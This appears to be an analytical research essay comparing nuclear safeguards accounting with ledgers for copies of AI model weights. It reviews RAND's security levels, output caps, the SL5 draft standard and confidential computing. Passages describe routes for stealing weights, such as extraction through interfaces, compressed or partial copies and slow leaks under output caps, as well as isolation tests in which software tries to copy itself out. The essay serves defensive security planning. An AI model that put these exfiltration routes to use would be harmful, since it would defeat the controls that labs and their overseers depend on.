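A dishonest operator could exploit measurement error by removing some plutonium and reporting honestly that the plant now holds less, hoping that inspectors will blame the instruments. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF. Inspectors use the balance equation to detect it, but this works poorly if σ(MUF) is large. The operator could instead take the plutonium and leave the old figures in the books. The MUF then looks normal, and inspectors can find the theft only by measuring the affected containers themselves. They measure a random sample of containers and test whether their results differ from the operator's by more than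 measurement error would explain.

An operator can also use cruder tricks, such as overstating how much plutonium went into the waste, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. To prevent borrowing, inspectors sometimes visit several plants at the same time or arrive at short notice on random dates.

### Miller's criticism and near-real-time accountancy

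Marvin Miller of MIT described the problem in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington advocacy group. According to Lyman, Miller calculated that inspectors could detect a diversion from Rokkasho with 95% confidence only if it exceeded 246 kg. The method was the same as above, and the slightly lower figure implies about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year instead of 8. Miller argued that the IAEA should require safeguards to meet its detection goals, partly because a system that met them would also deter thieves inside the plant.

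The IAEA had already conceded that it couldn't detect the loss of one significant quantity at such plants. It had adopted a looser goal, equal to the plant's throughput multiplied by the relative measurement error and by 3.29. That goal had disappeared from the agency's criteria by 1991. Lyman writes that some people saw this as a tightening of standards, but that it could also be a way to hide how poorly the method performed.

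Miller suggested more precise measurements in the chemical process, better measurements of waste, and much more frequent balances. Progress on the first seems to have been modest. Johnson acknowledged in 2006 that even an error of 0.7 to 0.8% at Rokkasho would leave the system far from its goal. At 8 tonnes a year and an error of 0.7%, the smallest detectable loss would still be about 184 kg, or 23 significant quantities.

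Near-real-time accountancy relies on more frequent balances. The operator keeps detailed, up-to-date records for inspectors, measures or estimates what is inside each piece of equipment, and closes the balance every week or even every day. The idea is fairly old. Ellis's *Development and Testing of a Near Real-Time Accounting System* describes a computerized version for the Barnwell reprocessing plant in the United States. The operator demonstrated it in cold tests, before any used fuel entered the plant.

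The arithmetic looks very good at first. About 154 kg of plutonium would pass through the example plant in a week, and a 1% error on that is 1.5 kg. Multiplying by 3.29 gives a detectable loss of about 5 kg, which is less than a significant quantity. With 52 tests a year, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean two or three false alarms. Cutting the rate to 0.1% a week would lower the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 5%, and would raise the detectable loss to only about 7.3 kg.

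This calculation leaves out the plutonium inside the equipment. A full physical inventory takes about a week, so a plant can't do one every week and still operate. It has to measure the material while the process is running. Kuperman and colleagues report a 6% error for one system at Rokkasho that does this. If the equipment held 100 kg of plutonium at both the start and the end of the week, and the errors in the two readings were independent, the detectable loss would rise to about 28 kg.

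Slow theft is also a problem, because someone who took 8 kg over a year would remove about 150 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly standard error. Inspectors can add up the weekly results, but how much this helps depends on the type of error. The weekly errors in the example would add up to a standard error of only 11 kg over the year if they were entirely random, but to the original 80 kg if they were entirely systematic. The Office of Technology Assessment still expected the method to improve the speed and sensitivity of detection, because it gives statisticians much more data to test.

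Supporters of the current system also answer that other safeguards supplement accountancy. Johnson wanted extra measures at Rokkasho, many of them during random, short-notice inspections, because the balance was so imprecise. The IAEA also argues that a government would need somewhere to turn stolen plutonium into a weapon, so if inspectors are confident that a country has no secret plants, they can do less at the declared ones. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that inspectors could find every secret plant, and they note that a thief could take the material abroad.

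Siegel and colleagues go further than Miller, proposing that authorities continuously know the location and form of all designated nuclear material, which they call positive inventory control. Every plant would update its book inventory daily, take physical inventories more often and store its most dangerous material in sealed containers that transmit data on their own condition. They consider the main obstacles to be political and institutional. That is more plausible for sealed containers than for liquids in pipes, and they call for more research on measuring material during processing.

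### What happened when plutonium went missing

A plant in Tokai, Japan, began making reactor fuel from plutonium in 1988, and staff soon noticed plutonium sticking inside its gloveboxes, the sealed enclosures in which they handled it. By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg. The operator could measure the residue in place, but with an overall uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kg for 69 kg. So even if all 69 kg was still in the gloveboxes, inspectors could not rule out the theft of a significant quantity.

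The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, and the operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute made the discrepancy public. The operator then shut the plant and spent $100 million to remove, clean and replace equipment. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg, though still not below 8 kg. The announcement came more than two years after the dispute became public, while the detection goal was one month.

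The reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger gap. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that over the plant's lifetime it had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the incoming fuel should have contained, a shortfall of nearly 3%. A few months later Japan revised the figure to 59 kg, attributing 106 kg of the difference to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal tubes that had held the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay. Lyman questioned how Japan could know these amounts so precisely, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste. The original estimates were uncertain too, because nobody had weighed the plutonium in the fuel before it arrived.

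Sellafield in England had both a MUF and a leak in 2005. In February an audit showed 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, nearly four significant quantities. Lyman attributes the figure to the site, while Kuperman and colleagues attribute it to the site's fuel factory. The operator, British Nuclear Fuels, replied that the figure did not mean anyone had removed material and described the statistical controls at THORP, its large reprocessing plant there, as the most advanced in the world.

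In May 2005 the public learned that a broken pipe at THORP had been leaking for months. About 83 cubic meters of dissolved fuel had escaped, containing 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium (about 24 significant quantities). The pipe fed one of the two tanks where the plant first measured incoming material, so less plutonium reached the tank than expected from the shipping records. The company's accounting staff noticed the difference in March, eight months after the leak began, and it took another month to find the leak.

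THORP's accountants did better than its safety instruments, several of which were broken. But anyone who had deliberately removed the same plutonium would have had a head start of several months. In 2001, the company and the European inspectorate, Euratom, described near-real-time accountancy at THORP as fully operational. After the leak, the company's review found that the accounting system was not designed to track material in real time and recommended introducing one that could.

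At Cadarache in France, by contrast, the records understated the amount of plutonium. When a plutonium fuel plant there closed in 2004, its operator, Areva, estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the gloveboxes. Workers dismantling the plant had collected 22 kg by October 2009, and the French Atomic Energy Commission expected the total to reach as much as 39 kg. If somebody had taken 10 kg of that residue before the cleanup, the workers would still have found more than the estimated 8 kg.

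## Can the method work for something that can be copied freely?

Nuclear accountancy requires a plant's operator to divide the plant into defined areas, record every transfer between them, regularly take stock of what each area holds, and explain any difference between the count and the records. A lab could do all of this with model weights, and parts of it would be easier than with plutonium. But the method also assumes that material taken from an area is no longer there, whereas someone can take a copy of the weights and leave the original in place.

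### How each part of the method carries over

A lab could treat each storage system, training cluster and serving site as a separate area. Its boundaries would be harder to monitor than a nuclear plant's, because encrypted weights look like any other encrypted data and a data center routinely sends out large amounts of data. The boundaries are therefore most useful if the lab keeps its weights in a few places with little other traffic.

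Receipt is easier to check for model weights than for plutonium. A plant that ships plutonium and the plant that receives it will get slightly different measurements, while a site that receives weights can compute the hash and know that every bit arrived. But moving a file between sites usually means copying it and then deleting the original, and the hash at the receiving site doesn't show that the original was deleted. The lab needs one record for the new copy and another for the removal of the old one.

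Weights have their biggest advantage over nuclear material when it comes to taking inventory. A reprocessing plant has to stop operating to take inventory, and the result is still imprecise. Software can list and hash every file in a storage system each night without interrupting anyone's work, and with no measurement error. Forgotten snapshots and caches are a bit like plutonium stuck inside pipes, except that software can find all of them if it is set to scan the right places. It can't find copies on a disconnected drive, such as one in a desk drawer.

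Discrepancies are also easier to explain. A ledger of weights tracks individual items, as the records of a storage site for nuclear fuel assemblies do. Every mismatch concerns a particular file, so the ledger needs no alarm threshold.

### Why a balanced ledger is compatible with theft

The balance equation for plutonium has a simple equivalent for copies:

unexplained difference = copies at the start + copies made or received − copies deleted or sent away − copies found

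Suppose a lab starts the month with 833 copies, makes 60 and deletes 50. It should have 843 and finds 843, so the difference is zero. Now suppose an engineer also copied one of the files onto a private drive and took it home. The lab still finds 843 copies, so the difference is still zero.

Stealing a copy of model weights leaves no shortage to measure, so a lab's measurements can't reveal the theft even though they are already perfect. This is a worse problem than the one at Rokkasho, where a theft leaves a shortage that measurement error can hide, and better instruments would help.

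The lab could use the equation to catch the engineer if it had recorded the copying. Its books would then show 61 copies made and an expected total of 844, one more than the lab counted. The closest nuclear parallel is a reactor, which produces new plutonium that the operator must add to the books. But reactors are few and easy to spot, whereas anyone who can read a whole weight file can copy it.

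The method is reduced to item accounting, which is a list of individually identified copies, and control of every act of copying. Controlling copying is much harder than keeping the list, because a computer has to read a file to copy it, but also to use it for ordinary work. A serving machine reads every number in the file when it loads a model, just as a thief's program does when it copies one. The lab would have to restrict which programs can read full sets of weights, log every full read, and treat each one as a new copy until somebody has established what happened to the data.

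Gaps in such a log cannot be repaired later. If a seal breaks on a drum of plutonium, inspectors can measure the contents again, and if nothing is missing they know about as much as they did before. If logging fails for six hours on a weight store, the lab can hash every file and find them all intact, but no inventory will show whether someone made a copy during that time.

### The debate over the nuclear comparison

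Most of the published argument is about how governments should control the spread of AI, a larger question than how a lab should track copies of its model weights, but some of it still applies.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. They describe the international nuclear system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium fit that description. They think AI has no equivalent, because people can copy technical knowledge indefinitely and trained models are software. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them into China, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology,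 and that its strategic value rises gradually with performance, whereas even one old, crude bomb transforms a country's position. They would rather build on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

This is a fairly strong objection to a worldwide control system. It is weaker against a lab that wants to account for its own unpublished model, because nobody else can get the weights unless a copy leaks. Horowitz and Kahn point out that companies have commercial reasons to make models widely available, but a lab can do that by selling access while keeping the weights to itself.

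The IAEA's significant quantity leaves some margin for small losses, because a bomb-maker needs several kilograms of plutonium. A lab's accounting has no such margin, because a thief needs only one copy of a model. But a model becomes less important as better ones appear, so the lab can eventually stop tracking it, whereas plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, find the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons partly useful because both need finite physical inputs. For AI, these are advanced chips, and few organizations have enough of them to build the most advanced models. Klyman and Piliero would therefore consider controlling who can build such models, but they think it will be next to impossible to stop a model from spreading once it exists, because it is software. This is probably too pessimistic about models with unpublished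 weights. Their examples are mainly models that developers release openly, and several labs have so far sold access to frontier models without any known theft of the weights, although a theft could have gone undetected.

A third position is that accountancy suits AI but weights are the wrong thing to count. *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, a post on the newsletter Fissionstack, starts from the US Department of Energy's use of an AI system to draft part of a reactor license application. The post proposes tracking three properties of each AI system together: a cryptographically verifiable identity that lasts between sessions, what the system can currently do (its memory, its tools and whether it can replicate itself), and its full line of descent. Operators would declare four kinds of event: when an agent is created, splits into two, merges with another,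 or is retired. Any other change would need its own declaration or count as an anomaly.

This is a sensible choice for someone who wants to know which AI system wrote a safety document, but it would do little against theft of weights. A weight file on a disk isn't running, so it has no sessions or tools, and copying it wouldn't trigger any of the four events. The post also claims that someone could write a balance equation for AI agents, with statistical alarm thresholds, but does not give one.

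Its most useful idea for a weight ledger is to treat continuity of knowledge as a number that falls when logging fails and recovers when an independent party vouches for the system. The system would automatically lose some privileges if the number fell below a set level. A lab could lower the number for its weight stores in the same way, but raising it again is more doubtful, since nobody can vouch afterwards that no one copied a file while logging was down.

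### How much do size and hardware help?

A defender of the nuclear comparison could reply that weights differ from ordinary information because they are bulky and a thief needs expensive machines to use them.

Bulk matters in nuclear security. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission leaves an item out of its strictest category of bomb-usable material if one person couldn't carry it inconspicuously, for example because it weighs at least 50 kg. It makes a similar exception for containers that each hold under 50 grams of material by its formula, so a thief would have to take more than a hundred of them to collect five kilograms.

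The size of the weights is an obstacle only when they are sent over a network. Sending the 16-bit version of the trillion-weight model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four and a half hours, and the 4-bit version would take 67 minutes. Either version fits on a drive that a person could hide in a pocket. Someone could also send the file in small pieces over several weeks, like the hypothetical thief with a hundred containers of plutonium, but nothing would be missing from storage afterward.

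Compression reduces the hardware requirement by a similar factor. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, a thief needs at least 25 chips to hold the 16-bit version and at least 7 to hold the 4-bit version, before allowing for working memory. Seven chips is still more than most amateurs have at home, but a criminal group could rent them. Governments, which are among the most capable potential thieves, may already have them. Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

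The size of the weights gives a lab a better chance of noticing a copy as it leaves, especially if the lab limits outgoing data, but compression removes about three-quarters of that advantage. Hardware costs limit who can use a stolen copy. Neither size nor hardware costs would make the theft show up as a shortage in the ledger.

### Numbered documents and cryptographic keys

Government rules for secret documents are a much closer precedent. A spy can photograph a document and put it back, so the people who wrote these rules already faced theft that leaves nothing missing.

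The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy has rules that are typical for tracking Top Secret documents. A control officer records how many copies of each document exist, including later reproductions, and who has them. Every handover produces a receipt, so the receipts form an unbroken chain, and staff take inventory at least once a year. The Treasury Department also requires a cleared official to watch the destruction of each document, and it forbids staff to leave Top Secret papers in a burn bag for someone to destroy later. Agencies number less sensitive papers too. Under the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Control of Classified Documents*, the first document the security officer received in 1993 would be numbered SEL-0001-93.

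This combines item accounting with control of copying, and a lab would need both. When staff follow the rules, an organization can tell whether a document is missing, who last signed for it and whether anyone destroyed it. An investigator who suspects a leak also gets a short list of people who had access.

Staff often didn't follow the rules. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Security* (1991) that an internal inventory at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons lab in California, had failed to find 12,000 secret documents. The laboratory had not assessed what their loss could mean for national security, so nobody could give assurance that the information was safe. In later testimony, GAO (1991) put the number missing at about 10,000 out of 600,000, or 1.7%. Most may have been clerical errors, but with that many gaps a real theft would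 have been hard to spot. At the US arms control agency, the Top Secret control officer had handed the job to a file clerk, and the records were little help in finding scores of missing papers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Agency Criticized for Its Handling of Top-Secret Documents*.

The United States guards cryptographic keys, the secret values that encrypt and decrypt messages, more strictly, using a system called COMSEC (communications security) accounting. A central office records which account holds which keys and equipment. Each account has a custodian, who signs for what arrives, reports what leaves and regularly sends the central office an inventory to check against its records. A two-person rule prevents anyone from handling the most sensitive keys alone. When a key expires, two people normally destroy it and sign a destruction certificate, which allows the custodian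 to close the entry.

COMSEC accounting has several features that ordinary document control lacks. An office outside the organization keeps a second set of records, so a custodian can't quietly correct a mistake. Keys also expire, often within days or weeks, which keeps the inventory small and limits what a thief gains. Many keys are now electronic and move between machines in encrypted form, so few people ever see them.

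Even so, from the late 1960s until 1985 a spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, photographed lists of keys and sold them to the Soviet Union. The lists went back into the safe, so the records showed nothing missing. Walker had at times been a custodian himself. A two-person rule makes this kind of spying harder if the second person is really watching, and a lab could adopt one for exporting weights. It could also copy the outside set of books and the machine-to-machine delivery. It can't copy the expiry dates, because a stolen model goes on working, unlike a stolen key, which can't open new messages once the users change it.

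### Why agencies stopped counting most documents

Much of this accounting disappeared in the 1990s. Officials wanted cheaper security after the Cold War, and the Joint Security Commission (1994) had instructions to design a system that was "simplified, more uniform, and more cost effective." The Defense Department regulation *Safeguarding* required inventories, copy logs and similar records only where technical, physical and personnel measures were not enough to deter and detect unauthorized access.

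*Control of Classified Weapons Data at the National Weapons Laboratories* (2000), a review by the Department of Energy's oversight office, reports that the department relaxed accounting for Secret documents in 1991 and 1992 and ended the requirement for Top Secret ones in 1998. Staff no longer had to write receipts, ask permission to make copies or mark each copy, and sites no longer had to take inventories that could run to millions of documents. By 2000 the Livermore lab had about a million classified documents and formally accounted for about 5,000 of them.

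In exchange, most sites lost the ability to tell whether a document was missing or who was responsible for it. In March 1999 the directors of all three weapons labs jointly asked the department to restore accounting for documents containing Secret and Top Secret nuclear weapons data. They said counterintelligence reviews had become much harder because nobody could establish who had seen a given design. Some organizations never stopped accounting for documents. Sandia National Laboratories kept its full system for Top Secret documents, and Air Mobility Command's *Top Secret Control* (2018) shows that part of the US Air Force still required accounting two decades later.

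The review recommended restoring formal accounting for the most sensitive material, but noted that an insider could still make unauthorized copies and that at most sites little would prevent this, even for documents in the accounting system. It suggested combining the records with control of copiers and data-transfer devices, and with a two-person rule for computer media holding large amounts of information.

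Cost is a weaker excuse for an AI lab, because software can do most of the counting and the ledger in the earlier trillion-weight example has 833 entries, not a million. The more relevant lesson from the 1990s may be to limit the system's scope. If a lab requires a full entry for every trivial file, staff will probably ignore the system or managers will abolish it.

### The Los Alamos disks

In 2000, two hard drives containing nuclear secrets disappeared from a guarded vault at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Staff noticed only because a fire led to an unscheduled check. The lab's records were weak, and it did not log when people on the access list entered the vault. The drives later turned up behind a copy machine, and four years afterwards the Sun Journal reported that the case was still unsolved.

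The department responded by restoring formal accounting for computer media with large collections of weapons data. Los Alamos also set out to build a system for the whole laboratory. *Sixty Percent Conceptual Design Report* (Gardiner, Graton and colleagues, 2003) describes the partly complete design. The project team included people from the lab's Safeguards Systems group.

Further counts turned up more discrepancies. In December 2003 the lab could not find ten classified disks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*, officials thought that staff might have destroyed them as planned but not logged it. In March 2004 the lab concluded that staff had destroyed another disk without proper paperwork.

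On July 7, 2004, staff reported two more classified disks missing. A week later a laser accident partly blinded a student. The director, Pete Nanos, halted all work with classified removable media on July 15 and nearly all other work at the lab the next day. On July 23 the Department of Energy ordered each of its sites that used such media at the higher classification levels to stop that work until the site had completed an inventory.

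GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) reports that office work and other low-risk activities resumed by mid-August, but the last library of classified media did not reopen until January 27, 2005, and the shutdown officially ended on May 27. Work on three nuclear weapons fell behind schedule. The lab also canceled a training session for IAEA inspectors, some of whom then went into the field without it. Los Alamos estimated the cost at $121 million, while the agency overseeing it gave an upper limit of $370 million. GAO considered neither figure accurate. Both include the response to safety problems, so the disks account for only part of the total. Other sites reported spending another $13.2 million on their own inventories.

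The two disks had never existed. Staff had created inventory numbers for them in advance, and employees later falsified the inventory records to hide the mistake, which turned a clerical error into an apparent security breach. The University of California (which ran the lab), the FBI and the National Nuclear Security Administration all investigated and came to the same conclusion. Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004) noted reports to that effect as early as mid-August, but the official finding took much longer. Linton Brooks, the head of the nuclear security agency, told Congress that it had taken several months to realize what had happened (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *A Review of Security Initiatives at DOE Nuclear Facilities*, 2005).

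The lab fired three people, and the government cut the university's management fee from a possible $8.7 million to $2.9 million, according to CBS News. Los Alamos also reduced the removable media it had to account for from over 90,000 pieces in January 2004 to about 23,000 in September, Brooks said. It moved the remaining pieces into central libraries, where full-time custodians checked them in and out.

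In a weight ledger, the two disks would be false entries, as would any disk that staff had destroyed without logging it. A lab could make the same mistake by reserving an entry for a checkpoint before a training run that then crashes. It can largely avoid this by having software create the entry, including the file's hash, only after the file exists. A false entry is expensive, but it is discovered when somebody looks for the item and can't find it. Severe penalties for a mismatch may encourage staff to hide the next one.

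The opposite error is an unregistered copy, which nobody looks for. This also happened at Los Alamos. Wen Ho Lee, a scientist the lab fired in 1999, admitted copying classified files and pleaded guilty to mishandling classified information, though prosecutors never charged him with espionage. Lee said the copies had been disposed of at the lab, but nobody found them.

The two kinds of error can also cancel out in the totals. If a ledger lists 1,000 copies, one of which no longer exists, and storage holds one copy that nobody registered, both totals are 1,000. The lab therefore has to compare individual copies in both directions. Checking each ledger entry against storage exposes false entries, and checking each file in storage against the ledger exposes unregistered copies. Neither check covers copies that have already left the lab. In 2006, after the new libraries and custodians were in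 place, a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information from Los Alamos, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008).

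## What do security proposals ask labs to do with copies?

An accurate ledger doesn't stop anyone from taking a copy away, so an AI lab also has to control who can copy its weights and how quickly data can leave its systems.

RAND's 2024 study is still the most detailed public advice on how labs should handle copies of model weights. It drew on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at frontier labs, and groups security measures into five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to the attackers they should stop. A lab at SL1 can probably stop amateurs. At SL2 it can stop most opportunistic professionals, at SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and at SL4 most routine operations by leading state-backed hackers. SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. The levels are benchmarks for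 security teams, not pass-or-fail tests.

### How the rules tighten from SL1 to SL5

At SL1, a lab encrypts its weights as best it can and logs which accounts accessed them and when. SL1 doesn't limit the number of copies. After a leak, investigators can use the log to list suspects, but it may not show whether an account copied the weights or just loaded them to run the model.

Under SL2, labs store weights on servers, not laptops. Some labs may not do even this. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, said labs sometimes still store weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

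RAND accepts that a lab at SL2 may have "multiple untracked copies" on its internal network, for example because researchers copied a model to another server. It asks that every copy follow the SL2 rules, and that the lab either prevent copies that break them or regularly search for such copies, but it doesn't ask the lab to count copies. Such a search is half of a reconciliation. It would find an unencrypted copy on an open server, but it could miss a forgotten encrypted copy on an approved server, because that copy breaks no rule. SL2 also leaves out insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

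At SL3, employees can no longer make copies at their own discretion. The lab keeps its weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, perhaps one each for training, research and serving customers. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve each deliberate copy of the full weights. They approve a fixed number in advance, and the lab monitors and records the copying. At most 20 people are able to make copies.

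These approvals are the closest thing to a ledger in the five levels, since each one could be recorded as an entry. But the levels have no matching rule for deletions, and they don't require anyone to compare the approvals with what is in storage later. RAND's examples are setting up a new data center and duplicating a production model, so it is unclear how the approval rule applies to copies that software makes automatically. An executive can't approve each of the roughly 2,100 checkpoints that an average large training run saves, so one approval would have to cover the whole run. Similarly, one approval could allow a serving site to run up to a certain number of replicas.

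SL3 also includes decoys. A lab might put a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, with an alarm that goes off if anyone opens the copy. Many experts doubt that decoys work. If a lab uses them, whoever reconciles the ledger needs a confidential list of them, or each decoy will look like an unregistered copy.

At SL4, the lab keeps weights only in setups that are physically separate from everything else except for a few carefully defined connections. It may have several such setups, each holding a copy. Hardware limits how much data can leave and prevents anyone from editing the monitoring logs. The lab tests the isolation by running software inside that keeps trying to copy itself to the internet, and a team of people looks for other ways out.

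SL5 requires either a completely isolated network or special devices that never release the weights. Any disk that leaves the isolated network must be too small to hold a hundredth of the weights. SL5 allows no spare or recoverable keys, so if staff lose the key to a copy, nobody can read that copy again. This makes it easier to close a copy's ledger entry, but a lab like Anthropic, which has promised to keep its old models, would have to be very careful with its keys. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

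### Three ways to work with weights

Researchers need to do much more with a model than send it questions. For SL3 and above, RAND suggests three ways to let them work without being able to steal the weights. The security team can add others or reject any of these.

One proposal is a reviewed interface, meaning software that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. Customers send it text and get back the model's answer. It could also let researchers fine-tune a model without seeing the weights, by offering two functions. The first runs the model forward and returns the results from its last layer. The second runs backward: it takes signals about how those results should change and returns the matching signals for the inputs.

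Certifying such software is hard because a function that looks harmless can expose the weights. If a function returns one weight per call, a short program could call it a trillion times and extract them all. An engineer could also extract the weights through an interface that scores the model on any error measure the engineer supplies.

Another option is to cap output. Researchers can run any code on the server that holds the weights, but only a small amount of data can leave it. At most 100 people would have this access.

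The last is an isolated room, where up to 50 people can do anything they want with the weights. The computers have no network connection or working ports, and guards stop electronic devices from entering or leaving. This relies on people being unable to carry out much information in their heads or on paper. The room is expensive and hard to scale, and RAND expects that hidden devices may become harder to keep out.

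A reviewed interface doesn't have to create any new copies that researchers can handle. The other two let researchers create as many copies as they like inside the boundary, including fine-tuned and merged versions, so a lab that uses them still needs a way to find out which copies are there.

RAND acknowledges that many current research methods don't fit any of the three. For example, popular software for debugging models and studying their internals needs full access to the weights. This gap is serious because research produces so many stray copies.

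### How low should an output cap be?

For capped output, RAND suggests that less than 1% of the size of the weights should be able to leave in a year. Its example is a server that can send out 400 kilobytes an hour:

400 KB × 24 hours × 365 days ≈ 3.5 GB a year

That is 0.35% of a 1-terabyte model, so a thief would need about 285 years to take all of it. RAND describes the same limit as about 100 bits per second, which is wrong. The correct figure is

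400,000 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 3,600 seconds ≈ 889 bits per second

The rounded figure would be about right for bytes, since the server can send 111 bytes per second. The mistake doesn't change the yearly total.

Another suggestion is to give each approved researcher a monthly quota of 1 GB, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. Stealing the 1-terabyte model through one account would take 83 years, but an attacker who controlled all 50 would need only 20 months. Together, the accounts could send out 600 GB a year, 60 times the suggested 1%. A lab that offered these quotas would therefore also need a lower cap on the total.

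The size of the file also overstates how much a thief has to take. RAND gives two reasons. A thief could take a 4-bit version, which is a quarter of the size of the 16-bit original. Many large models are also divided into parts called experts and use only a few of them for each token, so a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. Together, these would reduce the amount to a sixteenth of the original file. Thieves may find other ways to reduce it further, so RAND advises labs to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the file, and preferably smaller still.

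With a tenfold margin, the lab would treat its 1-terabyte model as if it were 100 GB. The 400 KB an hour would then come to 3.5% a year, above the suggested 1%, so the lab would have to lower it to about 114 KB an hour.

At SL4 the cap covers every network connection between the weights and the outside world, and the example limit is 5% a year. The table shows how long a thief who continuously used the whole cap would need to steal the trillion-weight model from the earlier calculations.

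| What the thief takes | Size | Cap of 1% a year | Cap of 5% a year | Cap of 5%, with a tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights at 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 100 years | 20 years | 200 years |
| The 4-bit version | 500 GB | 25 years | 5 years | 50 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit version | 125 GB | 6 years | 15 months | 12.5 years |

Without the margin, a 5% cap might not protect a model for long enough. A thief who needed only a quarter of the 4-bit version could steal that much in 15 months, when the model might still be worth stealing.

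A tight cap also restricts ordinary use. For this model, 5% a year is 100 GB, or about 25,000 bits per second. If a token takes about four bytes as plain text, the whole setup could send roughly 800 tokens per second. A service that sent 1,000 tokens a day to each of a million people would need almost 15 times as much. With the tenfold margin, the setup could send only 80 tokens per second.

This may help explain why the experts disagreed so much about output caps. RAND reports that some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work. A cap seems reasonable for a research server that returns charts and test scores, but much less workable for a popular chatbot.

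The SL5 limit allows up to 50 GB a month to leave the completely isolated network by all routes combined, including disks and paper. That adds up to 600 GB a year, which is more than the entire 4-bit version of the trillion-weight model. Several people have to review and approve anything that leaves, and removals should be rare, so the security depends mainly on the reviewers.

### The SL5 draft standard

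The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit that works with security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data center companies. It wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

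The draft asks labs to keep their most sensitive models in weight enclaves, small isolated networks inside a larger network that has no outside connections. All work that needs direct access to the weights, including training and fine-tuning, happens in an enclave. Only tested and signed code can run there, and researchers can't write and try out code on the spot. A lab may have several enclaves, but each one must fit inside a single facility, and no network may connect them directly.

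Hardware caps how much data can leave an enclave. To send more, for instance to move a whole model to another site, a lab has to carry the data on encrypted physical media. Sensitive operations on weights need two people's approval, and at least one of them must be a custodian from the most heavily vetted of five groups of staff. The lab can enforce this by splitting a secret between the two people, so that neither can act alone. Two authorized people must also be present whenever anyone is in the secure area.

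All this would make a ledger easier to keep, because people have to load, carry and receive each encrypted drive, and each drive can have a number and a signature. Software can copy a model to ten sites in an afternoon without anyone noticing. The drives are also copies until somebody wipes them, and Los Alamos found that an organization relying on numbered disks has to keep good records of them.

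Training across several sites would be especially awkward. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a lab might do some reinforcement learning across sites by carrying updates between them once a day, but they call the idea speculative. Two sites that each sent one drive a day would make 730 shipments a year. Thiergart and colleagues ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough to use instead.

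The draft lets each lab set its own output cap and assumes that the models are much larger than anything that needs to leave the enclave. If they aren't, the lab needs another form of protection. This size condition is easier to meet than it would be for a public chatbot, because the draft is mainly for labs that use their best models internally to automate AI research. To use less of the cap, a lab could strip out the model's reasoning before sending an answer, or send only an outline of an experiment for a weaker model outside to carry out.

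The draft doesn't require a register of copies. The only inventory it specifies is of suppliers, and the tamper-evident log it asks for records checks that chips are running approved code. Later versions will add controls from existing government standards and may require a register, which the European Union's code of practice for AI developers already asks for. The draft's rules protect only models that the lab itself has designated as dangerous enough, so somebody has to decide whether each checkpoint and fine-tuned version counts. That is difficult without a list of them.

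### An inventory of production models

A later list of controls from RAND does include maintaining a central inventory of an organization's production machine learning models, with governance and access control. Other controls on the list cover checking weights with hashes and digital signatures, backing them up regularly, and storing the backups securely.

"Production" models are normally the ones an organization uses to provide a service. An inventory of only those would omit training checkpoints, researchers' experiments and retired models. It might also omit backups, even though the same list includes them.

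It also matters whether the inventory lists models or copies. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example needed 833 ledger entries. An inventory of production models might have one entry for it, or two if the 4-bit version had its own. Even if the inventory listed every copy at the ten serving sites, it would have only 30 entries: ten for the 16-bit files, ten for the 4-bit files and ten for the groups of running replicas. Fine-tuned versions that customers use would add more entries, but most of the copies it left out would be checkpoints and research models, which probably get less attention from the security team.

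A production inventory is a sensible place to start, because the lab already has to know which models it is serving. The software that tracks those models could also record the other copies.

### Hardware that never releases the weights

A chip normally has to decrypt a model's weights before it can use them. Confidential computing makes this safer by having the chip decrypt the weights and run the model in a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read. Someone elsewhere can also verify which code the chip is running. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step.

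The current versions still have gaps. Thiergart and colleagues note that chip makers don't promise protection against physical attacks, and *CloakLM* (2026) warns that someone with access to the chip could read unencrypted weights from its memory. Its system breaks up and shuffles the weights in memory to make theft harder.

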